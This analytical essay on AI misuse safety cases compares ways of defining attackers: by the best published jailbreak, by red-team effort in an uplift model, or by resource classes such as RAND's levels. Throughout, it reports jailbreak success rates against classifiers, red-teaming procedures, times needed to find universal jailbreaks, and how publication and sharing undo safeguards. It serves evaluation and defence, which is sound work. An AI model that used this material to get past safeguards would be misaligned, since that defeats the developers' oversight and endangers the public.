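Published attacks on AI models may not stay useful for as long as conventional exploits do. Allodi and colleagues cite research which found that repairs can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable machines, because each owner has to install them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, so a published jailbreak may last days instead of years. When people run their own copies of a model, the developer can't force them to install a repair, which makes the situation more like conventional hacking.

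### Published attacks often fail on hardened systems

Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts that included many of the most effective attacks then known. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time against the same model with them. The bounty programme also suggested that old attacks did not work against the classifiers. Some participants tried prompts that had circulated for years, but Sharma and colleagues found none of the established universal jailbreaks among the successful attacks. Those jailbreaks still worked on models without classifiers.

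*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer classifiers with 28 jailbreaks from published research, bounty programmes and government testers. Most got almost none of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers, but one of the exceptions got 84% through on two of the three protected models. Automated tools can also take over much of the search for an attack, and the strongest one in this study got 92–100% of requests through.

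These results all come from Anthropic, which had already seen many of the attacks and could train its classifiers to stop them. Other developers' models may be easier targets. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

A repair also protects only the system that receives it. In Tensor Trust, a message that had beaten a player's defence succeeded in 86% of later attacks on that player before the defence changed, and in 36% afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that the success of wider groups of similar messages against other players stayed at about 25% over the same period. An attack copied after its first target has repaired the weakness may therefore still work elsewhere.

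The failure of old attacks is consistent with the best-available-attack definition, since it only lowers R. But when a well-defended model has no working public attack, skill matters a great deal, because people who can adapt a failed attack or find a new one have an advantage that nobody else can copy, at least until one of them shares the result.

### Answers may get worse, but less so on stronger models

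A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports that the loss varies widely between jailbreaks and that the best cause little or none. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

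Zhu and colleagues found that the tax falls as models improve. This matters because a consistently high tax would make a published jailbreak worth much less than its success rate suggests. They tested their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The researchers recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

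This seems right for a cautious developer, but the average of 7.7% may be too low for an unskilled user. For each jailbreak and set of questions, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and reported the one with the highest score. They could identify it because they had the correct answers, which a novice with a real question would not have. No single way of asking was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks, so a novice may choose a worse one without noticing.

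The loss also depends on the task. Averaged over all the models, it was 12% on the questions that depended most on recalling facts and 21.8% on those that required the most reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task that required acting rather than just answering questions, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. A person using someone else's jailbreak may therefore lose very little when asking for a few facts but a lot when having the model complete a long project. These tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones and covered only one developer's models, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

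In the same study, several elaborate jailbreaks got 52–92% of requests past strong classifiers but reduced the models' performance by roughly a third. An attacker choosing among published jailbreaks may therefore have to accept either more refusals or worse answers. The strongest automated attack avoided this trade-off, reducing performance by less than 5% on each of the protected models. If someone published its results in a reusable form, people who copied them could get both reliable access and good answers until the developer fixed the weakness.

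### When copying is enough

Two methods from the 2025 challenge show the limits of replacing skill with a shared attack. The winning team's jailbreak worked across all eight questions. Another participant also got all eight answers, but Anthropic judged that method only borderline universal. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last one.

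If both methods had become public, a reader could have used the universal one on questions he knew nothing about. To get all eight answers with the borderline one, he would have needed some skill at adapting jailbreaks and enough chemistry to supply the missing parts. A safety case can ignore skill at getting past safeguards if the attack is universal, but for a borderline attack it has to count only the people who could adapt the jailbreak and supply the missing knowledge.

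Many jailbreaks need little adaptation. All 28 that Zhu and colleagues tested use fixed templates, so a user can apply them to a new question without designing anything. A developer could check how much skill a published attack still requires by giving it to people who have never jailbroken a model and comparing their results with those of the person who found it. The testers should not tell participants which answers are correct, since a real novice wouldn't know. If the results are close, the developer can reasonably treat everyone who can obtain the attack as equally able to get past the safeguards. If the novices do much worse, the developer should find out whether they had trouble using the attack or recognising bad answers, because only trouble using the attack shows a lack of jailbreaking skill.

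A novice who copies an attack perfectly still gets only the model's answers. Whether the novice could use them to cause real-world harm is a separate question about uplift.

The case for ignoring skill is therefore strong when a public attack works on the current model, needs little or no adaptation, and gives answers reliable enough that the user doesn't have to check them. It is weak when every public attack fails, because then only people who can develop their own attacks succeed, and a claim about what others have published or put on sale doesn't cover them.

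## Is attacker effort a better measure?

When no public attack works on a model, an attacker's success depends largely on how long he keeps searching for his own. A definition by effort covers this case directly, because the developer estimates how long people would have to search before the model helps them, and how many would search that long. Clymer and colleagues have worked out this method in detail. The AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write their paper, presents it as one of several possible pathways.

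### From a red team's hours to a curve

Experts on the harm in question write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the plan they fear. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. Red-teamers then try to get the requests fulfilled, in any order and any wording, while the developer plots each red-teamer's progress as a curve against the time they spend getting past the safeguards.

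The shape of a curve matters as much as where it ends. Suppose two red-teamers each need 100 hours to get 50 requests fulfilled. One gets nowhere for 95 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and finishes in the remaining five. The other spends two hours on each request. Nearly all of the first red-teamer's time went to discovery, which anyone who copied his method could skip. The second's time went mostly to execution, so someone following his notes might still need most of the 100 hours. An average of the two curves would not show how either attack progressed.

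Clymer and colleagues want the red team to do at least as well as the attackers it stands in for. Their hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of beating safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors may not own shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Members of the public can also take part through a bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests. Red-teamers may submit an answer for grading every five minutes without penalty, which makes their task easier than a novice's.

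Account bans and identity checks need special treatment. Banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them keep their accounts and adds time to their scores instead. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't use.

A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish all the requests in an afternoon, while a real novice has other work to do between questions and may return to find the jailbreak repaired. The developer therefore repairs jailbreaks during the test every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. In the example, experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day.

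### From the curve to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues feed the curves into what they call an uplift model. It gives the expected harm per year as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, with t running from zero to infinity.

Here a is the number of attempts that experts expect in a year, and D is the expected damage from each success. The time a person invests in an attempt is t. Its probability density, f(t), describes how patient attackers are, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person invests t.

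Only p(t) depends on the AI system, and it has three versions: p_none when the developer releases no model, p_pre for a model without safeguards, and p_post for the model with its safeguards. Putting each into the formula gives R_none, R_pre and R_post. The uplift is U = R_post − R_none. (Clymer and colleagues print p_pre in their formula for R_none, but their definitions call for p_none.)

Experts estimate p_none and p_pre, the latter with the help of tests of what the unprotected model can do. The red team's results then turn p_pre into p_post:

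p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In this equation, r is the number of requests a person has made so far and Q is the number he makes per day with an unprotected model, so r/Q is the number of days those requests take. E(r) is the total time he must spend getting past safeguards to have r requests fulfilled. The equation means he reaches the same chance of success as he would with an unprotected model, but E(r) days later. Under this equation, safeguards reduce risk only because some people give up during the delay.

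Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but believe a developer can choose each one conservatively. For example, they assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model has safeguards, and that the AI system affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that this kind of case is hard to make when a few answers are enough for serious harm, because an attacker could finish before the developer reacts.

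### What publication does to the estimate

An invented example shows how much the source of a jailbreak matters. A novice needs answers to 200 requests and makes 10 a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unprotected model. Finding a jailbreak without help adds 60 days, while getting a published one adds half a day. Without any AI system, the same work takes 120 days. The time people invest follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share of attempts that last at least t days is e^(−t/30). There are 20 attempts a year, and 10% of those that last long enough succeed.

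| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 120 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 51% | 1.03 |
| Safeguards, each novice finds his own jailbreak | 80 | 7% | 0.14 |
| Safeguards, novices use a published jailbreak | 20.5 | 50% | 1.01 |

The safeguards cut the expected number of successes from about one a year to about one every seven years. Publication undoes 98% of that reduction, although the safeguards are the same and the novices are no more patient or skilled.

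Frequent repairs would restore some of the protection. If each published jailbreak lasts a day and another is always available, the novice has to get 20 of them, which takes half a day each. He then needs 30 days in total, and 37% of attempts last that long. That is better than 50% but much worse than 7%. Repairs would help far more if new jailbreaks appeared less often than the developer removed old ones.

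The results also depend heavily on how long attackers persist, which experts can only guess. If attempts lasted 180 days on average instead of 30, 64% would last the 80 days needed to find a jailbreak alone, and 89% would last the 20.5 days needed with publication. The safeguards would then do little even if nobody published anything. With an average of 10 days, the shares would be 0.03% and 13%, so publication would multiply the risk by almost 400. Readers therefore can't calculate the risk from a developer's red-team hours unless the developer also says how long attackers persist.

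### How long experts take

Xander Davies leads attacks on safeguards at the AI Security Institute, where his team has tested models from most of the leading developers. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives these approximate times to a universal jailbreak:

| What the team attacked | Time needed |
|---|---|
| An older model, with a public attack the team already knew | 10 minutes |
| A model released six months later | More than 7 hours |
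| One model, for biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same model, for other kinds of harm | 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes to 5 hours |

The institute's finding that one model took about 40 times as long to break as another comes from the top two rows, but the times in those rows cover different work. The ten minutes cover only using an attack the team already had, while the seven hours include finding one that worked. The comparison does show progress, because the older attack evidently was no longer enough, but it doesn't show that the newer model would resist a published attack 40 times as long.

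A 40-fold increase in effort also may not reduce risk much. Seven hours is about one working day, and in the invented example, a one-day delay would reduce the share of attempts that last long enough from 51% to just under 50%. A novice would have to take about 60 times as long as the institute's team to face the 60-day delay in the table.

That may be realistic, since the team has done this work for years. But if the developer uses experts' hours, as Clymer and colleagues' rules on hiring imply, it may reject safeguards that would stop nearly every novice who works alone. If it instead multiplies those hours by a guess at how much slower novices are, the estimate becomes wrong as soon as an expert shares his result. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious evaluations might "cry wolf" and burden developers for nothing, but here publication could make the cautious figure accurate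 overnight.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says that his team is working on better ones. The team also develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improve. The seven-hour figure therefore partly reflects the tools the team had at the time, and the same people might break the same model faster a year later. Davies also attributes the longer times to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to models becoming more capable, so a developer has to measure again for a more capable successor and can't assume that it will take longer to break.

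The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has more recent evidence. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the office's investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026 and got usable information for planning an attack from each in less than 12 hours. The office acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Unlike the institute, the office didn't require one method that worked on a whole class of requests. The result makes it hard to claim that such information takes weeks to get, but it can't be compared with Davies's hours.

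Attacker effort can be measured in money as well as hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for each of four models. The costs differ by more than a hundredfold, and for the two strongest models, no reliable jailbreak was found for less than about $14,000. Measuring cost is useful when attackers pay for automated searches, which may take few hours of anyone's time. It has the same weakness as measuring hours, because only the first person to find a jailbreak has to pay that cost.

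Effort spent attacking one model can carry over to the next. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak made for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, worked on the new model without any changes. A red team that timed its own search from scratch would have measured effort that an attacker who knew about the jailbreak could skip.

### What persistence adds

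Measuring attacker effort can reveal differences between models that a test with one try per request misses. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models by the technology company Cisco, which compared single messages with conversations in which the attacker keeps adapting. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, single messages succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. When attackers persisted, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%, respectively.

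Persistence didn't always help attackers. Amazon's three Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than single messages, and one of them had the lowest rate of the 15 models tested, at about 8%. For more than half of the models, the rates in the two kinds of test differed by at least 15 percentage points. A developer can't infer one result from the other, so it has to test persistence directly. Cisco's tests also included milder content, such as profanity, so the rates may not apply to requests about weapons.

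For weapons, there are newer results from Gray Swan (2026), a security company that launched a public record of its tests in December 2026 and says that it funds them itself. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that an attack on a model's safeguards succeeds within one attempt:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
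| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, adds that the tracker found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. It gives no figures for how much. The rates for one attempt allow a wide range of answers. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards after about 50 attempts, and past Gemini 4 Neon's after about 12. If the safeguards always stopped the same attacks, repeating them would achieve nothing. A success in these tests is also a single failure of the safeguards, which may be far from the 200 answers in the invented example. The sustained results would be more useful for an effort estimate than the headline rates, especially if they recorded attempts and account bans together.

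### Why averages mislead when attackers share

Gray Swan also runs competitions in which the public attacks models. In a November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or about once in every 36 attempts. That average is a poor guide to how individuals did, because only 1,179 participants, or 26%, had any success.

The average rate of one success per 36 attempts describes hardly anyone in the competition. If everyone had made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, with that chance of success each time, practically every participant would have broken something. So either most participants made very few attempts, or a minority was much better than the rest, or both. Successful participants averaged 133 breaks each.

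Using the red-teamers' average time in the uplift model would understate the risk even if nobody shared anything. Suppose one red-teamer in ten needs 6 days to find a jailbreak and the other nine need 66, for an average of 60. With the average, 7% of attempts in the invented example last long enough. Using each red-teamer's time separately gives 9.3%, because the fast one raises the risk more than the slow ones lower it. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by combining the curves into a distribution, which keeps the differences between people.

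Their distribution has the fast red-teamer represent one attacker in ten, which is right as long as attackers work alone. If they share jailbreaks, the relevant time is the shortest one any of them manages. For example, if the fast attacker publishes his jailbreak, the other nine no longer need 66 days, and the share of attempts that last long enough rises to about 50% for everyone.

That shortest time depends on how many people are searching. If each needs 60 days on average and has a constant chance of success at every moment, 100 people searching independently will have their first success after an average of 0.6 days. A red team of ten could measure the 60-day average accurately and still be badly wrong about when a model with millions of users will first be jailbroken.

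Discovery effort still has some value, because a jailbreak that is harder to find will usually take longer to become public. But it protects everyone until someone publishes a jailbreak, rather than delaying each attacker separately. Suppose one in five attempts in the invented example takes place while a working jailbreak is public. The expected number of successes is then 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 1.01, or about 0.31 a year, and almost two-thirds of that comes from attempts that use the public jailbreak. Doubling the time it takes to find a jailbreak alone, from 60 to 120 days, would lower the total only to 0.22. Even if nobody could find one alone, the total would still be 0.20 unless the extra difficulty also made publication rarer.

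### Where the two definitions meet

Clymer and colleagues have a good reply to much of this, because they let red-teamers use what others have found. During deployment, the red team may search the internet and social media, read research papers, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets, with the same resources as a novice. If someone posts a jailbreak, the red team should be able to find it as quickly and easily as a misuser could. Its members would then get requests fulfilled much sooner, which would raise their curves and the estimate of risk.

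Under these rules, effort no longer means the time it takes to invent an attack. An attacker will take whichever route is cheaper, so the term in the uplift model becomes

E(r) = min(discovery, acquisition) + execution(r).

If no suitable attack is public or on sale at a price the attacker can afford, he has to search for one. Once a good attack is easy to get, the effort of discovering one no longer affects the result, and the effort-based definition gives the same answer as the best-available-attack definition. The two disagree only if the developer insists that "effort" means working alone.

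The combined measure shows the benefit of making misuse take a week longer, which R, the share of requests that the strongest available attack fulfils, does not. It can also distinguish a published attack that takes an hour to use from one that takes a month, and it connects the test to expected harm, which the developer ultimately has to keep low. R is easier for an outsider to check because it doesn't require an estimate of attackers' patience. A developer could use R to decide whether a new public attack matters and the uplift model to estimate how much it matters.

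The reply works less well before release. Only the developer can use the model then, so nobody else can have posted a jailbreak tested on it, and the red team can copy only attacks on earlier or similar models. If those fail, almost all the time shown in the curves is discovery time. The curves may be accurate on the day of release but far too optimistic a week later, when many more people are searching for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the tests during deployment and simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak.

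Red-teamers also may not benefit from each other's discoveries. The rules give them access to what outsiders publish, but each red-teamer still produces a separate curve, and a jailbreak that one finds needn't help the rest. The developer could address this by giving the best jailbreak to red-teamers who haven't seen it and timing them again. Clymer and colleagues suggest something similar for testing repairs. When jailbreaks are rare, their developer makes several variants of one that a red-teamer has found and gives them to others to see how quickly repairs take effect. The same exercise would show how long an attack still takes when the red-teamer doesn't have to find the jailbreak.

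The developer would then have two estimates of risk, one for attackers who search alone and one for attackers who start with the red team's best jailbreak. If the higher estimate is acceptable, the safety case doesn't depend on how hard the jailbreak was to find. If only the lower one is acceptable, the developer has to show that working jailbreaks will rarely be public or won't stay public for long, which red-team hours alone can't establish. In the invented example, uplift would stay within a limit of 0.5 successes a year only if fewer than about 46% of attempts took place while a working jailbreak was public.

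## Are skill, money and organisation better measures?

Some attackers achieve more with an hour of effort than others. A hundred salaried specialists can do things in a month that one hobbyist could not do in ten years. Many security schemes therefore begin by describing what attackers know, what they can spend and who works with them. Attackers with similar means form a resource class.

### Whom AI developers have in mind

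Clymer and colleagues define the novice in their example by his limited resources. He is inexperienced and has a budget of under $30,000. He also has no organisation behind him, since they treat "novice" as equivalent to "lone wolf". He only has to be inexperienced in the field in which he wants to cause harm, so a professional red-teamer who knows no biology would count as a novice for biological misuse, even if he could break a model's safeguards in a day.

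Developers also describe attackers in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of the Forum's members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A threshold is the level of model capability at which the developer adds safeguards or further tests. Almost all of the thresholds concern help that narrows the gap between people with little training in hacking and specialists. The frameworks generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although the Forum notes that these groups may be able to do the most harm.

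Some thresholds did not specify an attacker. Anthropic's threshold covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and Google DeepMind's covered enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Amazon's specified a moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. The comparison of these thresholds dates from 13 February 2026, shortly before Anthropic rewrote its framework, so the wording may have changed. By June, Anthropic was explicitly considering well-resourced attackers when it assessed Mythos 5.

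A threshold of this kind describes the person the model would help, so a safety case that copied it would not specify whether that person has a jailbreak.

One idea in Amazon's threshold carries over to the best-available-attack definition. The threshold counts only uplift beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide, so Amazon has to know what an attacker could download before it can judge what the model adds. Under the best-available-attack definition, the developer likewise has to find out which attacks on its safeguards are publicly available.

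### RAND's five levels

In AI security, the most detailed classifications of attackers by resources concern theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. RAND, a US research organisation, defined five levels of "operational capacity" for attackers who might try this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and also applies them to the theft of research ideas.

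| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
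| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's figures for people, time and money refer to a single operation. An experienced hacker who attacks targets at random falls under OC1, and a capable group that makes a low-priority attempt falls under OC2. RAND's budget measures what an attacker spends on one attack rather than what they own, so it resembles the b in the best-available-attack definition.

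RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible 38 attack methods would be at each level against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so resources matter a great deal for these methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for research ideas and found several methods that even OC1 attackers could use, because those methods rely on mistakes by the victim's staff rather than on the attacker's skill. The experts agreed more about the lower levels than about OC4 and OC5, where states keep most operations secret.

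RAND acknowledges that it has combined funding, expertise, staffing, access and infrastructure into one scale. Each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it, and readers are supposed to choose the one that fits best. The novice from Clymer and colleagues fits badly because his $30,000 is three times the OC2 budget, but he may know less about breaking into systems than an OC1 hobbyist. A scale on which money and skill rise together leaves out people with savings but no skill, who have the most to gain from a market in ready-made attacks.

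### Older schemes that separate the tool from its user

Government security experts noticed this difficulty well before anyone was jailbreaking language models. In 2013, the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, written for the US Department of Defense, sorted attackers into six tiers by skill and resources:

- **Tiers I and II** mainly exploit known vulnerabilities. Tier I attackers rely on code that others wrote, while Tier II attackers can build some tools themselves.
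- **Tiers III and IV** can discover new vulnerabilities. Tier IV attackers work in larger, well-funded teams, either criminal or state.
- **Tiers V and VI** are states that can create vulnerabilities in well-protected systems, for example by tampering with products before delivery. Tier VI states can also use spies and run many such operations at once.

The boundary between Tiers II and III is close to the public attack frontier, since attackers in Tiers I and II depend on weaknesses that someone has already revealed. The board thought that well-executed defences could stop these attackers, but that defending against known vulnerabilities would not be enough for Tiers III and IV. For Tiers V and VI, it wanted deterrence as well.

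The board wrote that low-tier attackers can use some very sophisticated tools "developed and exposed by others", and that attack toolkits cost only $40 to $4,000. With these, almost anyone could exploit any known vulnerability that the owner had not fixed. A Tier I attacker can therefore do more whenever a better-equipped attacker's tool leaks, even though he remains in Tier I. States can also lend capabilities to proxies, which gives a middle-tier organisation some of the power of a higher tier.

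The board expected powerful attackers to use the simplest method that would achieve their aim. Doing so saves their best techniques for later and lets them blend in with the many less capable attackers who use the same tools. A developer that catches someone using a public jailbreak therefore can't conclude that the person is an amateur.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) classifies the tools instead. Its *Common cyber attacks* (2016) defines commodity capability as tools and techniques that are openly available on the internet and relatively simple to use. Bespoke capability means tools and techniques developed for a specific purpose, which require more specialist knowledge. In the terms used for jailbreaks, a commodity attack has low acquisition and execution costs. Bespoke capabilities usually become commodities once someone discovers their use, sometimes within a few days.

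The NCSC's distinction between commodity and bespoke attacks is the nearest official precedent for the best-available-attack definition, but the two treat expensive attacks differently. The NCSC reported in 2016 that unpublished software vulnerabilities sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds. It would class an attack using one as bespoke, whereas the best-available-attack definition would include it for any attacker who could afford the vulnerability. The NCSC's "commodity" category therefore corresponds to what is available to an attacker with little or no money to spend.

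The British government based a scheme called Cyber Essentials on the distinction. According to IASME's *The reality of cyber risk*, officials worked with industry to identify the most common threats, which they called commodity attacks, and the technical measures needed to stop them. The result was a set of five basic controls for organisations. The scheme is still in use, and NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) sets out version 3.3 of its requirements.

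According to the NCSC's white paper, an organisation that consistently applies the recommended measures will probably stop most commodity attacks, but it has to assume that an attacker with bespoke capabilities will get in and must rely on detecting the intrusion afterwards. A misuse safety case could similarly make a firm claim about public attacks and a weaker one, supported by monitoring, about attackers who develop their own.

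In one NCSC case study, a continuing espionage campaign against the UK energy sector used several commodity techniques. The NCSC judged that basic controls would have stopped this attack, but that the attackers might well have tried something else. The NCSC chose its cases to show that basic controls are worth having, so they are not evidence of how often spies depend on public tools. But they do show that an organisation that can build its own tools may not bother, much like the work-averse attacker that Allodi and colleagues describe.

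### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, turn an attacker's resources into points. Evaluators score five factors for each attack:

- elapsed time
- expertise
- knowledge of the target, from public information to closely guarded secrets
- window of opportunity, or how hard it is to get enough access to the target
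- equipment

A product that resists everything below a certain total can claim protection against attackers of that strength.

GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, sets the general method beside the smartcard version, which scores identification and exploitation separately. The two use different ranges for the same factors:

| Factor | General method | Smartcard identification | Smartcard exploitation |
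|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) to 10 (over four months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) to 8 (multiple experts) | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

In the general method, window of opportunity adds between 0 points, for unlimited access, and 10, for difficult access.

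Nobody designed these tables for AI models, but they can show what publication does to a jailbreak. In an invented example, experts from several fields spend seven months finding a universal jailbreak for a model that any customer can use. They rely on public information and ordinary computers. They then post the jailbreak, and a layperson copies it and puts it to use in an afternoon. Leaving out equipment and access, which publication doesn't change, the scores are:

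| Factor | General method, before publication | General method, after publication | Smartcard identification | Smartcard exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Expertise | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 1 | 13 | 3 |

If an evaluator using the general method rescores the jailbreak after publication, its score falls from 27 points to 1. Under the smartcard method, the total stays at 13 + 3 = 16 as long as the evaluator counts the work of creating the attack, although only the 3 points describe someone who reads the post. The June 2020 edition of the guide behind ENISA's draft mentions the publication of a script on the internet when it explains why evaluators must separate the two phases.

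Two changes to the example show which protections still work after a jailbreak is published. If the experts had needed critical inside knowledge of the safeguards, the general method would have added 11 points before publication and none after, since the post contains everything the reader needs. If the developer had instead made access difficult, such as by using strict identity checks and prompt account bans, that would have added 10 points both before and after publication. The score would then have fallen from 37 to 11 rather than from 27 to 1, with access accounting for almost all of the remaining difficulty. A developer that expects its jailbreaks to leak has good reason to invest in access controls, though it should also check whether anyone is selling verified accounts.

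The Common Criteria factors are much the same as the ones RAND uses, but a Common Criteria evaluator applies them to an attack and can lower the score when the attack becomes easier. RAND applies them to an operation by a certain kind of attacker, so publishing an attack changes what attackers at each level can do but not the levels themselves. GlobalPlatform points out that smartcards often cannot receive updates, while makers of connected devices often repair them regularly. A hosted AI model is more like a connected device, so a single rating at release would soon be out of date.

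### What resource classes do well

Some attacks are hard to repeat even when the method is public. During the Cold War, Soviet agents replaced a part in 16 typewriters at US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, and the altered machines transmitted what the typists wrote. The Defense Science Board describes the operation in detail, including the agents' use of customs checkpoints to get at the machines. A reader still couldn't repeat it without engineers, a workshop and control of a border. Almost no one has the resources to carry out attacks like this, so a description of the attacker's means is much more informative than a list of public techniques.

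RAND puts insiders in OC3 even though they have far less money and expertise than the criminal groups in the same level, because robust protection against either requires a comparable investment. An employee with permission to change the safeguards does not need a jailbreak, so a survey of public attacks would miss this threat. Part of Clymer and colleagues' argument that the safeguards will stay in place is that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove them. This does not cover insiders, so a separate argument about staff access would be needed.

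Resource classes also help to estimate how many attackers there are. The Defense Science Board drew its tiers as a pyramid, with a vast number of parties in the lowest two and only a few states at the top. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. These rough judgements give a developer a starting point for estimating the number of attempts. A public attack frontier doesn't provide this information, because it describes the attacks people could use without indicating who wants to use them.

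The attacker's identity matters for deterrence too. The board thought that the US could deter states because they have much to lose and because investigators could probably trace an attack on that scale. It did not expect deterrence to work on terrorist organisations or lone wolves. Similarly, a misuse safeguard that relies on reporting users to the police may deter a student but not a foreign intelligence officer protected by their government.

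Finally, definitions based on an attacker's resources stay usable for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues could reprint RAND's levels unchanged two years after RAND introduced them, whereas a list of the best public jailbreaks would have been useless after a few months. A regulator that wants one set of terms to cover many models over many years will find resource classes much easier to write into a rule.

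But a stable definition doesn't keep a claim true. If a developer claims that its model withstands OC2 attackers, and an OC4 group's jailbreak then appears on the open web, the claim becomes false even though the definition of OC2 hasn't changed. The developer therefore still has to watch for new public attacks, and may not realise this if it has defined its attackers only by their resources. RAND makes a related point about its own scores, which estimate what was feasible at the time and could change substantially.

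### Reading a budget as purchasing power

Classifying attackers by their resources is most misleading when a poorly resourced attacker can download a well-resourced attacker's work. RAND's report gives an example from conventional hacking, a $180 cable that gives an attacker full remote control of any device it is plugged into. Developing the cable takes an engineer's skill, but buying it takes less than a fifth of an OC1 budget. NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) describes the same trend on a larger scale, as the spread of advanced intrusion tools lowers the barrier to entry for both criminals and states.

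Defenders of resource classes can reasonably reply that a budget can cover the attacks an attacker can buy, as well as the tools he can build and the staff he can hire. The definition then includes every free attack and any attack for sale within his budget. Clymer and colleagues treat the novice's $30,000 this way, letting red-teamers buy jailbreaks with the same resources as a novice.

The three invented attacks from earlier fulfilled 20%, 60% and 95% of harmful requests and cost nothing, $500 and $20,000 respectively. An OC1 attacker with $1,000 and an OC2 attacker with $10,000 can both buy the second attack but not the third, so as buyers they are equally dangerous. An OC3 group of ten experienced professionals can buy the third, but so can the novice with $30,000, who would get just as far past the safeguards with it.

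Under this reading, the novice's resource class becomes a best-available-attack class with b = $30,000. As long as the attack is easy to use, his inexperience no longer stops him from getting past the safeguards. The safety case should apply the limit on experience only to what he can do with the answers.

The developer also has to decide how much of the budget is available for the attack. A novice who must spend $12,000 of his $30,000 on materials has only $18,000 left, which is too little for the third attack. A safety case that depends on that difference would be risky, because he might borrow money, share the cost or wait for a discount. The cautious choice is to assume he can spend the full $30,000 on the jailbreak and to treat the materials as a separate obstacle.

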